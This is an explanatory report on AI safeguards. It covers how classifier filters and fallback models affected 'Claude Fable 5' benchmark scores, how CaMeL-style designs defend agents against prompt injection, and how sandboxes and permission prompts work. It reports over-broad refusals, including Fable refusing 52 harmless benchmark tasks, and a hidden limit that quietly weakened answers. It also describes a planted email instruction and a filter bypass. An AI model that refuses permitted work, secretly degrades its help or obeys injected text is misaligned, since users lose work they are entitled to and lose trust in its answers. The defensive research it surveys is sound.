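Anthropic gave no Fable score for ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity filter blocks that kind of work. Mythos scored 84–93%, depending on how long it could work, and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%. A Fable user therefore probably loses about five points on such a task if blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, and the whole score if they don't.

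### What outsiders measured

Independent testers had to decide how to score a question that Fable never answered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, collects their different solutions. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, counted the fallback answers as Fable's. About 8% of the tasks in its index went to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions, and Fable still came first with a score of 64.9. Another firm, Vals AI, scored Fable both ways:

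| Test | Fallback answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index barely moved, presumably because few of its tasks involve the blocked subjects. On GPQA Diamond, however, Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Both GPQA scores are correct. The higher one applies to someone who asks these questions in a Claude app, and the lower one to a developer who leaves the API on its default setting.

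On GPQA, falling back to Opus 4.8 recovered almost 98% of the score that Fable lost to its filters. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own run, and Fable scored about one point lower with the fallback and nearly 39 points lower without it. The test favors the fallback because Opus can already answer most of the questions correctly, and Anthropic considers GPQA too easy to be worth reporting for future models.

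Agents' Last Exam, which sets agents long tasks with checkable results, shows a larger loss. Fable's filters fired on about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over those tasks partway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the two models together passed 17.6% of the tasks that Opus took over.

Diversion may have lowered Fable's score by about five points, but that estimate assumes the diverted tasks were as hard as the others. The filters diverted 35% of the tasks based on their science content, so those tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. If they are harder for every model, some of the gap would have appeared without any filter, and if they are easier, diversion lowered the score by more than five points. Running Mythos on the diverted tasks would settle this, but nobody outside Anthropic could do that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides a rough check because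 Anthropic's filters don't affect it. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable had completed alone and 24.0% of the full set, so the diverted tasks were about as hard for it as the others. If the same is true for Fable, five points is a reasonable estimate.

Fable's published score over all the tasks, 22.0%, doesn't quite match these numbers. A score of 17.6% on the 35% of tasks that were diverted and 22.8% on the rest would average 21.0%. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks unequally or counted some diversions differently, so it is safer to read the overall score as 21% or 22%. Either way, Fable scored slightly below GPT-5.5, and it might have matched GPT-5.5 without its filters.

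The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified tests on Fable. Anthropic stores everything customers send to Fable for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, and the foundation wouldn't share its secret questions on those terms. The storage rule is another drawback of the safeguards, and it affects any organisation with confidential data, even if a filter never fires.

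*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June, gives a better idea of which subjects the filters blocked. The tester sent Fable 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects. The filters blocked all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

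The filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology mostly because Anthropic had chosen to divert most requests about biology and chemistry, whatever their level, until it could train a narrower filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports that Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology questions, which fits this policy.

### The hidden limit on AI development

At launch Fable also had a safeguard that made its help with building frontier language models less effective without telling the user. This covered work such as the software that trains them across many machines. Anthropic was worried about speeding up rivals whose safeguards might be weaker. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since removed. Under that wording, Anthropic would rewrite the prompt, add a "steering vector" to the model's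 activations to push its behaviour in some direction, or apply a light form of fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning changes weights or adds new ones, so that last method isn't strictly a wrapper.) Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted with dismay.

Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking or biology already did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard at first. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives, so the company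 could release the model sooner.

That trade-off is real, and the limit affects only 0.03% of traffic, but that figure leaves out most of the damage. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the question, use another model or treat the answer with more caution. With a hidden limit, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the problem was hard, the model made a mistake or Anthropic made the answer worse. Anyone working near the restricted subject then has to double-check every answer, including those no safeguard affected.

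Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, made the same distinction. He found the visible filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. His objection to the hidden limit was that he couldn't trust the model in his own profession of building language models. He also suspected that the limit had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. Making the fallback visible addresses the complaint about trust but not the one about motive. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

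### The June suspension and a stricter filter

On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models, after Amazon researchers got past Fable's filters and used it to identify some software flaws. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models. Tom's Hardware reported that this included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with an additional classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

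Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* reports that the model hadn't fundamentally changed. Anyone who tested Fable in June could therefore repeat the test in July to get a fairly clean measurement of the new classifier's effect. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* does this for three kinds of work.

| Kind of work | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
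| Debugging with data from running systems | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Across the two kinds of software work, the average score fell from about 65.5% to 54.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so one extra classifier removed about half of Fable's lead over it. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, and office work was unaffected.

Debugging suffers because a model looking for a fault in a running service does many of the same things as a model looking for a flaw to exploit. *False Positives*, an article on the site it-daily, reports that low-level projects in C, C++ and Rust were hit hardest, and that a word such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project file could be enough to trigger a block. Both are ordinary programming terms, and "unsafe" is a Rust keyword. In one documented case, the system wouldn't look for unused code without first switching to Opus.

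It isn't clear that the new classifier added much safety. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws that Fable had found. In the one case where Fable had also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Sending such requests to Opus 4.8 therefore denies an attacker very little. The classifier did help get Fable back on sale, which mattered far more to most customers than the lost points on debugging.

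### Narrower filters, from August to November

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It also consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing.

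Most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now reach Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The improvement therefore mainly helps patients, students and doctors. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would still "generally" fire on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement has no figure for how much harmful content it misses. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a looser boundary.

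The cybersecurity safeguards improved next, with the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reports an 85% reduction for biology, but this is probably August's improvement counted again, since Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

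The 60% fall counts all interventions, not just false positives, and some of it came from a change in the rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that anyone may now use the model to look for security holes in source code, as with Opus 5, but looking for them in compiled programs is still not allowed. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so this rule separates the two groups better than a ban on the whole subject. A researcher would call the change a large drop in false positives or a weaker filter, depending on whether they had originally counted searching source code for holes as legitimate or dangerous.

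The classifier also blocks less of the work that Anthropic had always meant to allow, such as patching known vulnerabilities and responding to break-ins. It still blocks more of this work than the filters on Opus 5 do, because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking and Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it. In Anthropic's automated attack tests, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, which is reasonably good evidence that the classifier now blocks less legitimate work without being easier to bypass.

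Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Science questions had caused most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis saw in June, so the gap of only 0.7 points is encouraging. For hacking and protein design, the page lists scores only for Mythos, because Fable's filters are meant to block those abilities.

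Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that need those abilities can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Such trusted access adds information about who is asking, which a text classifier lacks. If a vaccine laboratory and a would-be poisoner typed the same question about a virus, no classifier threshold could separate them, but an identity check might.

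The burden then shifts to the applicants, who have to prove who they are and wait for an answer. Some can't apply at all. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026) notes that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US companies and individuals at launch. A vaccine laboratory in Brazil could not get access then, however good its reasons.

### What a better fallback is worth

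A developer can make each false positive do less harm by improving the fallback model, without changing the filter. In June, Mythos 5 scored 66.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to health professionals, and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, scored 56.9. Suppose the launch filters diverted every question of this kind. A clinic whose software received only refusals would lose all 66 points, while a clinic with fallback would lose 9.1. If the August update then stopped 85% of the diversions, the average loss with fallback would be 0.15 × 9.1, or about 1.4 points. A new fallback model that closed half of the gap with Mythos 5 would reduce that loss to about 0.7.

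By August, Anthropic had changed the fallback for biology requests to Opus 5, a newer model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from *The Batch*'s publisher, gives Opus 5 a score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis index and Fable 5 with fallback a score of 60. So a user diverted on an ordinary question that mentions a gene or a drug probably got an answer that was nearly as good. But the index averages over many fields, and a specialist could still get a much worse answer, since Anthropic chose Opus 5 partly for its weaker knowledge of dangerous biology.

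A developer can't always use its best available model as the fallback, because the fallback also answers the requests that the filter was right to stop. In November Anthropic was still sending cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were both on sale. This is probably because Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52.4% of trials in the Firefox test, about six times Opus 4.8's rate. A fallback can improve only as fast as developers can raise a model's general ability without also raising its dangerous ability. The two seem very hard to separate in cybersecurity, because writing good code and finding flaws in it take much the same skill.

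This leaves programmers worse off than doctors. When the filter wrongly stops a debugging session, the programmer gets a weaker model, and the gap between that model and Fable grows with every release.

### Weaker than what?

The most serious complaint about Fable is that its filters keep it from doing some scientific work. Anthropic said at launch that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of the 14 protein targets in one study had yielded strong candidates. Biologists who paid for Fable that day got answers from Opus 4.8 instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of diverted biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he otherwise thought Fable was very obviously the best model available. The filters also cost Anthropic some business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests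 between different developers' models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic never denied that the filters were too broad. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said at launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In its defence, Anthropic says that narrowing the biology filter first would have delayed the model's release for everyone by weeks or months.

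The dates make this believable, since Fable 5 launched with the broad biology filter on 9 June and the narrower one arrived 59 days later, on 7 August. Programmers gained from not having to wait until August, even though the suspension took away almost three weeks of that time. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test of production-quality programming, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. Biologists would have had Opus 4.8 all summer either way. The early release gave attackers two more months to work on the filters, and it imposed the storage rule and the hidden limit on people who hadn't expected them, but hardly any users would have been better off waiting.

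So whether the filters made the model weaker depends on what it is compared with. Fable is weaker than Mythos wherever the filters fire. It is at least as good as Opus 4.8 on nearly everything, though at twice the price. It also gives customers more than they had between 12 June and 1 July, when no public version was available.

Any filter looks good compared with no release. Even a version of Fable that diverted nine in ten harmless requests would be more useful than a model that nobody could buy. Outsiders also can't check the developer's account of what it would have done otherwise. Anthropic's defence is more convincing if it has a time limit. If a narrow filter would have taken two months to build, the fair comparison is with no release for those two months and with the narrow filter after that. By this standard, Anthropic did well by patients and students, who got their narrower filter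 in August, and fairly well by programmers, who got theirs in September.

Professional biologists were still waiting in November, so the argument about delay no longer applies to them. Blocking them now has to be justified by the danger of the capability itself and by how quickly the verification programme can let legitimate researchers through.

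## Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions: CaMeL

The filters on Claude Fable 5 are meant to stop users from doing harm. With prompt injection, the user is honest and the danger comes from something the agent reads. Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages, and one newsletter includes an instruction for any AI assistant to add the sender's webinar to the calendar. The assistant may well add it, because a language model receives the user's request and the newsletter as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from text to be summarised. An unwanted calendar entry is harmless, but the same assistant may also be able to share files or pay bills.

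Developers can train models to ignore such lines, or screen incoming text with a filter. Both help, but neither is guaranteed to work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite work in which attackers got past a dozen defences of this kind. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead organises the agent so that outside text can't add to the list of actions the agent takes.

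### One request, four parts

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model can act but never sees untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but can't act. CaMeL adds a set of policies and an interpreter, a program that runs another program line by line. In a small example adapted from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a user writes, "Find Bob's email address in the team channel and send him the message 'Meeting at 3 pm'."

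The privileged model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but none of the messages in the channel. It writes the whole plan in advance, in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes = read_channel("team")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", notes)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3 pm")
```

The second line calls the quarantined model, which reads the channel and returns an address. This model has no tools, so if a message in the channel contained an instruction to delete files, the worst the model could do is return a bad answer. That answer is stored in the variable `address`, and the privileged model never receives the contents.

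The interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.

| Value | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| "team" | The user's request | Yes |
| `notes` | Whoever wrote in the channel | No |
| `address` | The quarantined model, reading `notes` | No |
| "Meeting at 3 pm" | The user's request | Yes |

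When data from several sources is combined, the label on the result lists only the readers allowed to see every source. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carla may receive a summary of both.

Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. Suppose the policy for `send_message` requires a trusted recipient. It denies the call on the third line, because the address came from the channel. If the address really is Bob's, this is a false positive, which the user can fix by confirming the address. A looser policy might let the message through because a meeting time isn't secret. Someone who had planted a false address in the channel would then learn the meeting time, but they couldn't make the agent send anything else, because no line of the program does so.

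### What the design guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the agent taking only actions set out in a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Outside text can determine which branch of an "if" statement the program takes, but it can't add a branch. CaMeL also guarantees that the policies apply to every tool call.

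Neither guarantee makes the text itself correct. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One of the emails could cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and the agent would still send it to the right person as planned. A policy could require the content to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside email. CaMeL also can't help if the privileged model misunderstands the user or if the policies are badly written.

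The labels can also miss some of the influence of untrusted text. For example, a program might set a task's priority to "high" if an email looks urgent and to "low" otherwise. The word "high" comes from the program, so it can carry a trusted label even though the choice depended on an outsider's email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis of several agent designs, shows that labels based on data but not conditions aren't enough for every program. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by labelling the conditions too, but the extra untrusted labels will tend to cause more blocked calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests replacing Python with a simpler language built for security, because features such as exceptions make information flow hard to trace.

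The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. When one CaMeL agent gives work to another, its instructions can include untrusted text, which the second agent's privileged model then treats as the user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version called multi-CaMeL that keeps instructions and data in separate channels between agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL.

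### The cost on ordinary tasks

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark that most of this research uses. The benchmark simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the workplace chat program Slack, with 70 tools and 97 legitimate tasks, such as counting the day's appointments. The revised CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL completes about 77% of the tasks, compared with about 84% for an undefended system.

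Nikolaou and colleagues got a lower score when they ran CaMeL with its policies on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks. They didn't test the undefended agent, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with CaMeL. But at least 17 failures, or 18% of the tasks, were false positives. That rate would be intolerable in a chatbot's filter, but it is less serious here because the agent can ask the user to approve the blocked action.

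Microsoft's FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, gives a better idea of where the losses come from. Like CaMeL, it tracks labels and uses a quarantined model, but its planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables. The planner may read a variable's contents, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so the policies block most actions with serious consequences.

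Costa and colleagues also sorted the AgentDojo tasks by hand. They call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data is, and data-dependent if the right sequence depends on what the agent reads. The table compares the share of these tasks with the success rates without attacks.

| Tasks | Number | Data-dependent | Undefended agent (GPT-4o) | FIDES with policies (GPT-4o) | CaMeL with policies (Haiku 4.5) |
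|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 5% | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70% |
| Travel | 20 | 10% | 70.0% | 41.0% | 45% |
| Banking | 16 | 44% | 98.8% | 52.5% | 38% |
| Slack | 21 | 43% | 93.3% | 47.6% | 29% |

FIDES lost 16 points on office tasks and about 46 points on both banking and Slack, where far more tasks are data-dependent. Over all 97 tasks, it succeeded on about 52%, against 82% for the undefended agent. An agent that enforced the same policies in the simplest way, by treating all its decisions as untrusted once it had read any untrusted text, completed fewer still, about 41%.

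Travel doesn't fit the pattern. Only two of its 20 tasks are data-dependent, yet the loss was 29 points. The problem was that GPT-4o handled the variables clumsily. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, instead, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

### Why particular tasks fail

Some tasks, such as doing whatever is on today's to-do list, fail because nobody could have written the plan in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues examined failures of CaMeL and multi-CaMeL and found that most came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Often, the result of one step showed that another was needed. An ordinary agent would have added the step, but CaMeL can only follow paths already in its program. In several cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the calling agent's program continued without detecting the mismatch.

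The model also has to write code that extracts information from a tool's output without seeing that output, so it must know the format beforehand. The researchers therefore had to add exact descriptions of every tool's output. They regard this as a modest job that a company does once for each set of tools.

Other tasks have an easy plan but break a policy. One AgentDojo user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file. The plan is always to read the file, extract the account and amount, and pay. But if the file is untrusted, so are the account and amount, and a sensible policy won't let untrusted text determine where money goes. FIDES blocks most such banking tasks too. Costa and colleagues describe these failures as intended, and they are right, because a thief could exploit an agent that pays whatever account a file names, but the failures will still annoy a user who has already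 checked the bill.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT reduces the work wasted on these failures by checking the program before it runs. It can check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can currently open a file. CaMeLoT completed 51 tasks, about the same as CaMeL, but it rejected bad plans before the agent made any tool calls.

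AgentDojo's tasks are short, which probably makes designs that plan first look better than they would on longer tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that such designs are less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent repeatedly changes its approach based on feedback. This matters less if the feedback is trusted. There is no reason for a system like FIDES to hide an error message produced by the user's own code, but there is if the code came from a stranger.

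### Counting the approvals an agent needs

Kolluri and colleagues, who also work mostly at Microsoft, argue that these comparisons are unfair to designs like CaMeL and FIDES. They put the reported loss at up to 30% and say it comes from comparing a protected agent working alone with an undefended one that is allowed to do anything. In practice, many companies require a person to approve an undefended agent's important actions. An agent that tracks labels needs approval only for actions that break a policy.

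They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking a person for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia is built on FIDES but gives the planner the policies, so that the planner can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. With no limit on approvals, Prudentia on o4-mini finished 73.2% of tasks with 19.2 approvals in total, and FIDES finished 75.7% with 36.8.

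This argument works well for a bank, which would never let an agent make payments unsupervised. It is weaker for someone who lets an agent run freely and accepts the risk, because that person already gives no approvals.

Prudentia did better than an undefended agent when the pages it read contained attacks. In WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, an agent must post a comment or upvote a post despite planted instructions meant to divert it. Across four models and both sites, Prudentia completed more tasks than the undefended agent in seven of the eight combinations and the same number in the eighth, and no attack on it succeeded. With o4-mini on Reddit, completion rose from 36.1% to 63.9%. The planted instructions often confused the undefended agent but never reached Prudentia's planner. However, neither task depends on untrusted text, so WASP doesn't test the cases where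 this kind of design has the most trouble.

### Agents that operate a computer

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got CaMeL to work for an agent that looks at a screen, clicks and types. CaMeL seems a poor fit for such an agent, which normally decides each click from what it has just seen, so they had the privileged model write a program with branches for many possible screens. At each step, the program gets a description of the screen from a quarantined model, checks a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was for situations that didn't come up.

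The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a desktop-computer benchmark. This figure is based on 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defense. The protected agent completed 62 of them when given five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. A user who can't tell which of the five attempts worked would get a success rate closer to 28%.

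The paper also reports that the design improved the score of a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, by 19%, from 24.4% to 29.0%. But the higher score allowed three attempts at each task, and the lower one appears to allow only one. The improvement disappears when both systems get one attempt, since the protected agent's score then works out at 22.0%, slightly worse than the small model alone. Even this comparison favors CaMeL, because a much larger model wrote the protected agent's plans.

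CaMeL's overhead is moderate. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sends the full history back to the planner at every step. Planning once uses far fewer tokens, at least when the plan works. However, CaMeL is slower than a light filter even on simple tasks. *ToolFence* (2026), which ran several defences on AgentDojo, found it significantly slower than those that only filter text or adjust the prompt, since a CaMeL program is usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

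The guarantee is also weaker when an agent operates a computer through its screen. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it can't do much to restrict clicks, because a click might close a window or buy a car. Foerster and colleagues found that a deceptive page could still make the program take the wrong one of its own branches, and that extra checks didn't reliably prevent this. A program with 40 yes-or-no checks in a row could in principle take 2⁴⁰ routes, or about a trillion. Real programs have far fewer because many branches are nested, but limiting the agent to routes the planner wrote still constrains it much less here than it did for the three-line message to Bob.

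### Have stronger models narrowed the gap?

Stronger models have mostly narrowed the gap in scores between protected and ordinary agents. In Costa and colleagues' tests without policies, FIDES scored 23.7 points below the ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 6.3 points below with o1. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared five models on two benchmarks: MultiAgentDojo, which is AgentDojo with the tools divided among several agents, and AssetOpsBench, which has tasks about industrial equipment. In each pair of scores, the first is without CaMeL and the second is with a separate CaMeL agent in every role.

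| Model | MultiAgentDojo | AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% → 13.4% | 64.3% → 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 81.2% → 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 75.9% → 55.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 87.5% → 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% → 84.4% | 88.4% → 67.0% |

On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 lost about half of its successes and GPT-5.5 lost about a sixth. Fable 5 lost even less, but its figures cover only the 45 tasks it didn't refuse. It refused the other 52 although they contained no attack, perhaps because the benchmark's setting looks like a security test. On AssetOpsBench, Fable 5 lost 21 points, more than GPT-4.1 did, so better models don't always lose less.

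The general trend probably arises because a strong model is better at foreseeing what could happen and writing a branch for it. Foerster and colleagues found the same with computer agents. Changing the model that reads the screen moved the five-attempt score by only 3.3 points, while the choice of planner mattered a lot. The best planner, GPT-5, completed 12 of 17 tasks, and weaker planners often left out the fallback branches.

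None of the runs in the table used policies, so they measure only how much performance drops when the agent plans without seeing untrusted text. Real policies would add the false positives described above, and a better planner can avoid only some of those. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested a rival system called ELBA with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, in a simulation of successful attacks. ELBA completed about 73% of the users' tasks without policies and 44% with them. Some AgentDojo attacks replace text that the task needs, so scores under attack can understate any agent's ability, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out. This affects both of ELBA's scores, so most of the difference must come from the policies.

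Better models have also reduced CaMeL's measured benefit. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL, so adding it lowered the model's score by 13 points and left no successful attacks for it to prevent. GPT-5.5 could still be vulnerable to other attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that a large public competition produced successful attacks on every frontier model it tested. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on whether anyone has seen an attack before, an advantage that a benchmark with a fixed set of known attacks can't measure.

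### Is the loss a matter of principle?

If untrusted text can't influence an agent's choice of actions at all, the agent can't do tasks in which the right action depends on that text. Suppose a user makes the same request on Monday and Tuesday, and the only difference is an untrusted email that calls for one action on Monday and another on Tuesday. The agent must do the same thing on both days, so it will be wrong on at least one of them, however capable the model is.

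However, the argument applies only to data-dependent tasks, which make up 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks by Costa and colleagues' classification. An agent that failed all 20 and completed everything else would score 79%, so these tasks can account for at most 21 of the about 30 points that FIDES lost with GPT-4o. At least nine points were lost on tasks that the design could have completed, and a better model might recover those.

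The argument also assumes that the text has no influence at all, and none of these systems is that strict. CaMeL can handle a user's request to book a meeting if an email asks for one, because the user has already named the action and the email supplies only a yes or no, which is one bit of influence. FIDES can record this limit in its labels, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email and still reject free-form text. Choosing one of eight listed actions takes three bits. Many tasks need no more than that, and it is very hard to fit a harmful instruction into three bits if all eight actions are harmless.

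Sometimes an agent needs to follow open-ended text, and someone has to decide how far to trust it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. An agent that asks before each action would interrupt the user ten times, while Prudentia can ask once whether the email is genuine and then do all ten. This is sensible if the user reads the email properly, but the guarantee then depends on the user's judgement.

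ELBA instead lets a subagent read untrusted text, such as a stranger's web page, and use tools to act on it, but only in ways the source of the text would be allowed to. ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and about 15% more with them off. Much of CaMeL's loss on Slack therefore comes from its strict separation of planning from reading, and a different design can recover it.

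No design that protects an agent from prompt injection can also let it take a serious action just because an unverified stranger's text said to. An undefended agent can do this, and benchmarks count it as useful when the text happens to be honest, but attackers rely on the same ability.

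## Approving an agent's actions one by one: sandboxes and permission gates

CaMeL's advance planning doesn't suit coding agents well, so developers usually let the agents choose one action at a time, with risky actions checked before they run. When Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network.

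Approving each action would be very safe if people read every request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks, and that people who saw more prompts paid less attention to each. Users approved about 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

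Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people guarding their own files would probably do better. The decline is stronger evidence of fatigue than the overall rate is, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

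### Sandboxes

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts by setting limits in advance on what the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two limits. Commands can change files only inside the project folder, and they can connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both, including on any program that a command starts. The sandbox needs both limits because an agent with open network access could send out the user's passwords, and one that could change any file could easily escape the sandbox.

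Inside these limits the agent runs largely without asking, and Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84%. But the limits hinder tasks that need something outside them. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. The agents worked first with no restrictions, then without administrator rights, and finally under a strict policy that also made most of the file system read-only and allowed connections to only about 200 domains.

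Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strict policy. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Taking away administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of those 7.4 points, and the further limits, including those on files and the network, accounted for the other 1.8. Nearly all of the loss came from the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Success barely changed on the other 50. Every agent also cost between 16% and 167% more to run, mostly because agents built elaborate workarounds.

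A sandbox may permit an action the user doesn't want, such as deleting half the project, or block one the agent has a good reason to take. A person or another system still has to decide what to do in these cases.

### Automatic approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a permission gate in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the classifier, which is a Claude model, reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and decides whether the user authorised the latest action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also doesn't see the results of the agent's tools, which keeps most hidden instructions from reaching it.

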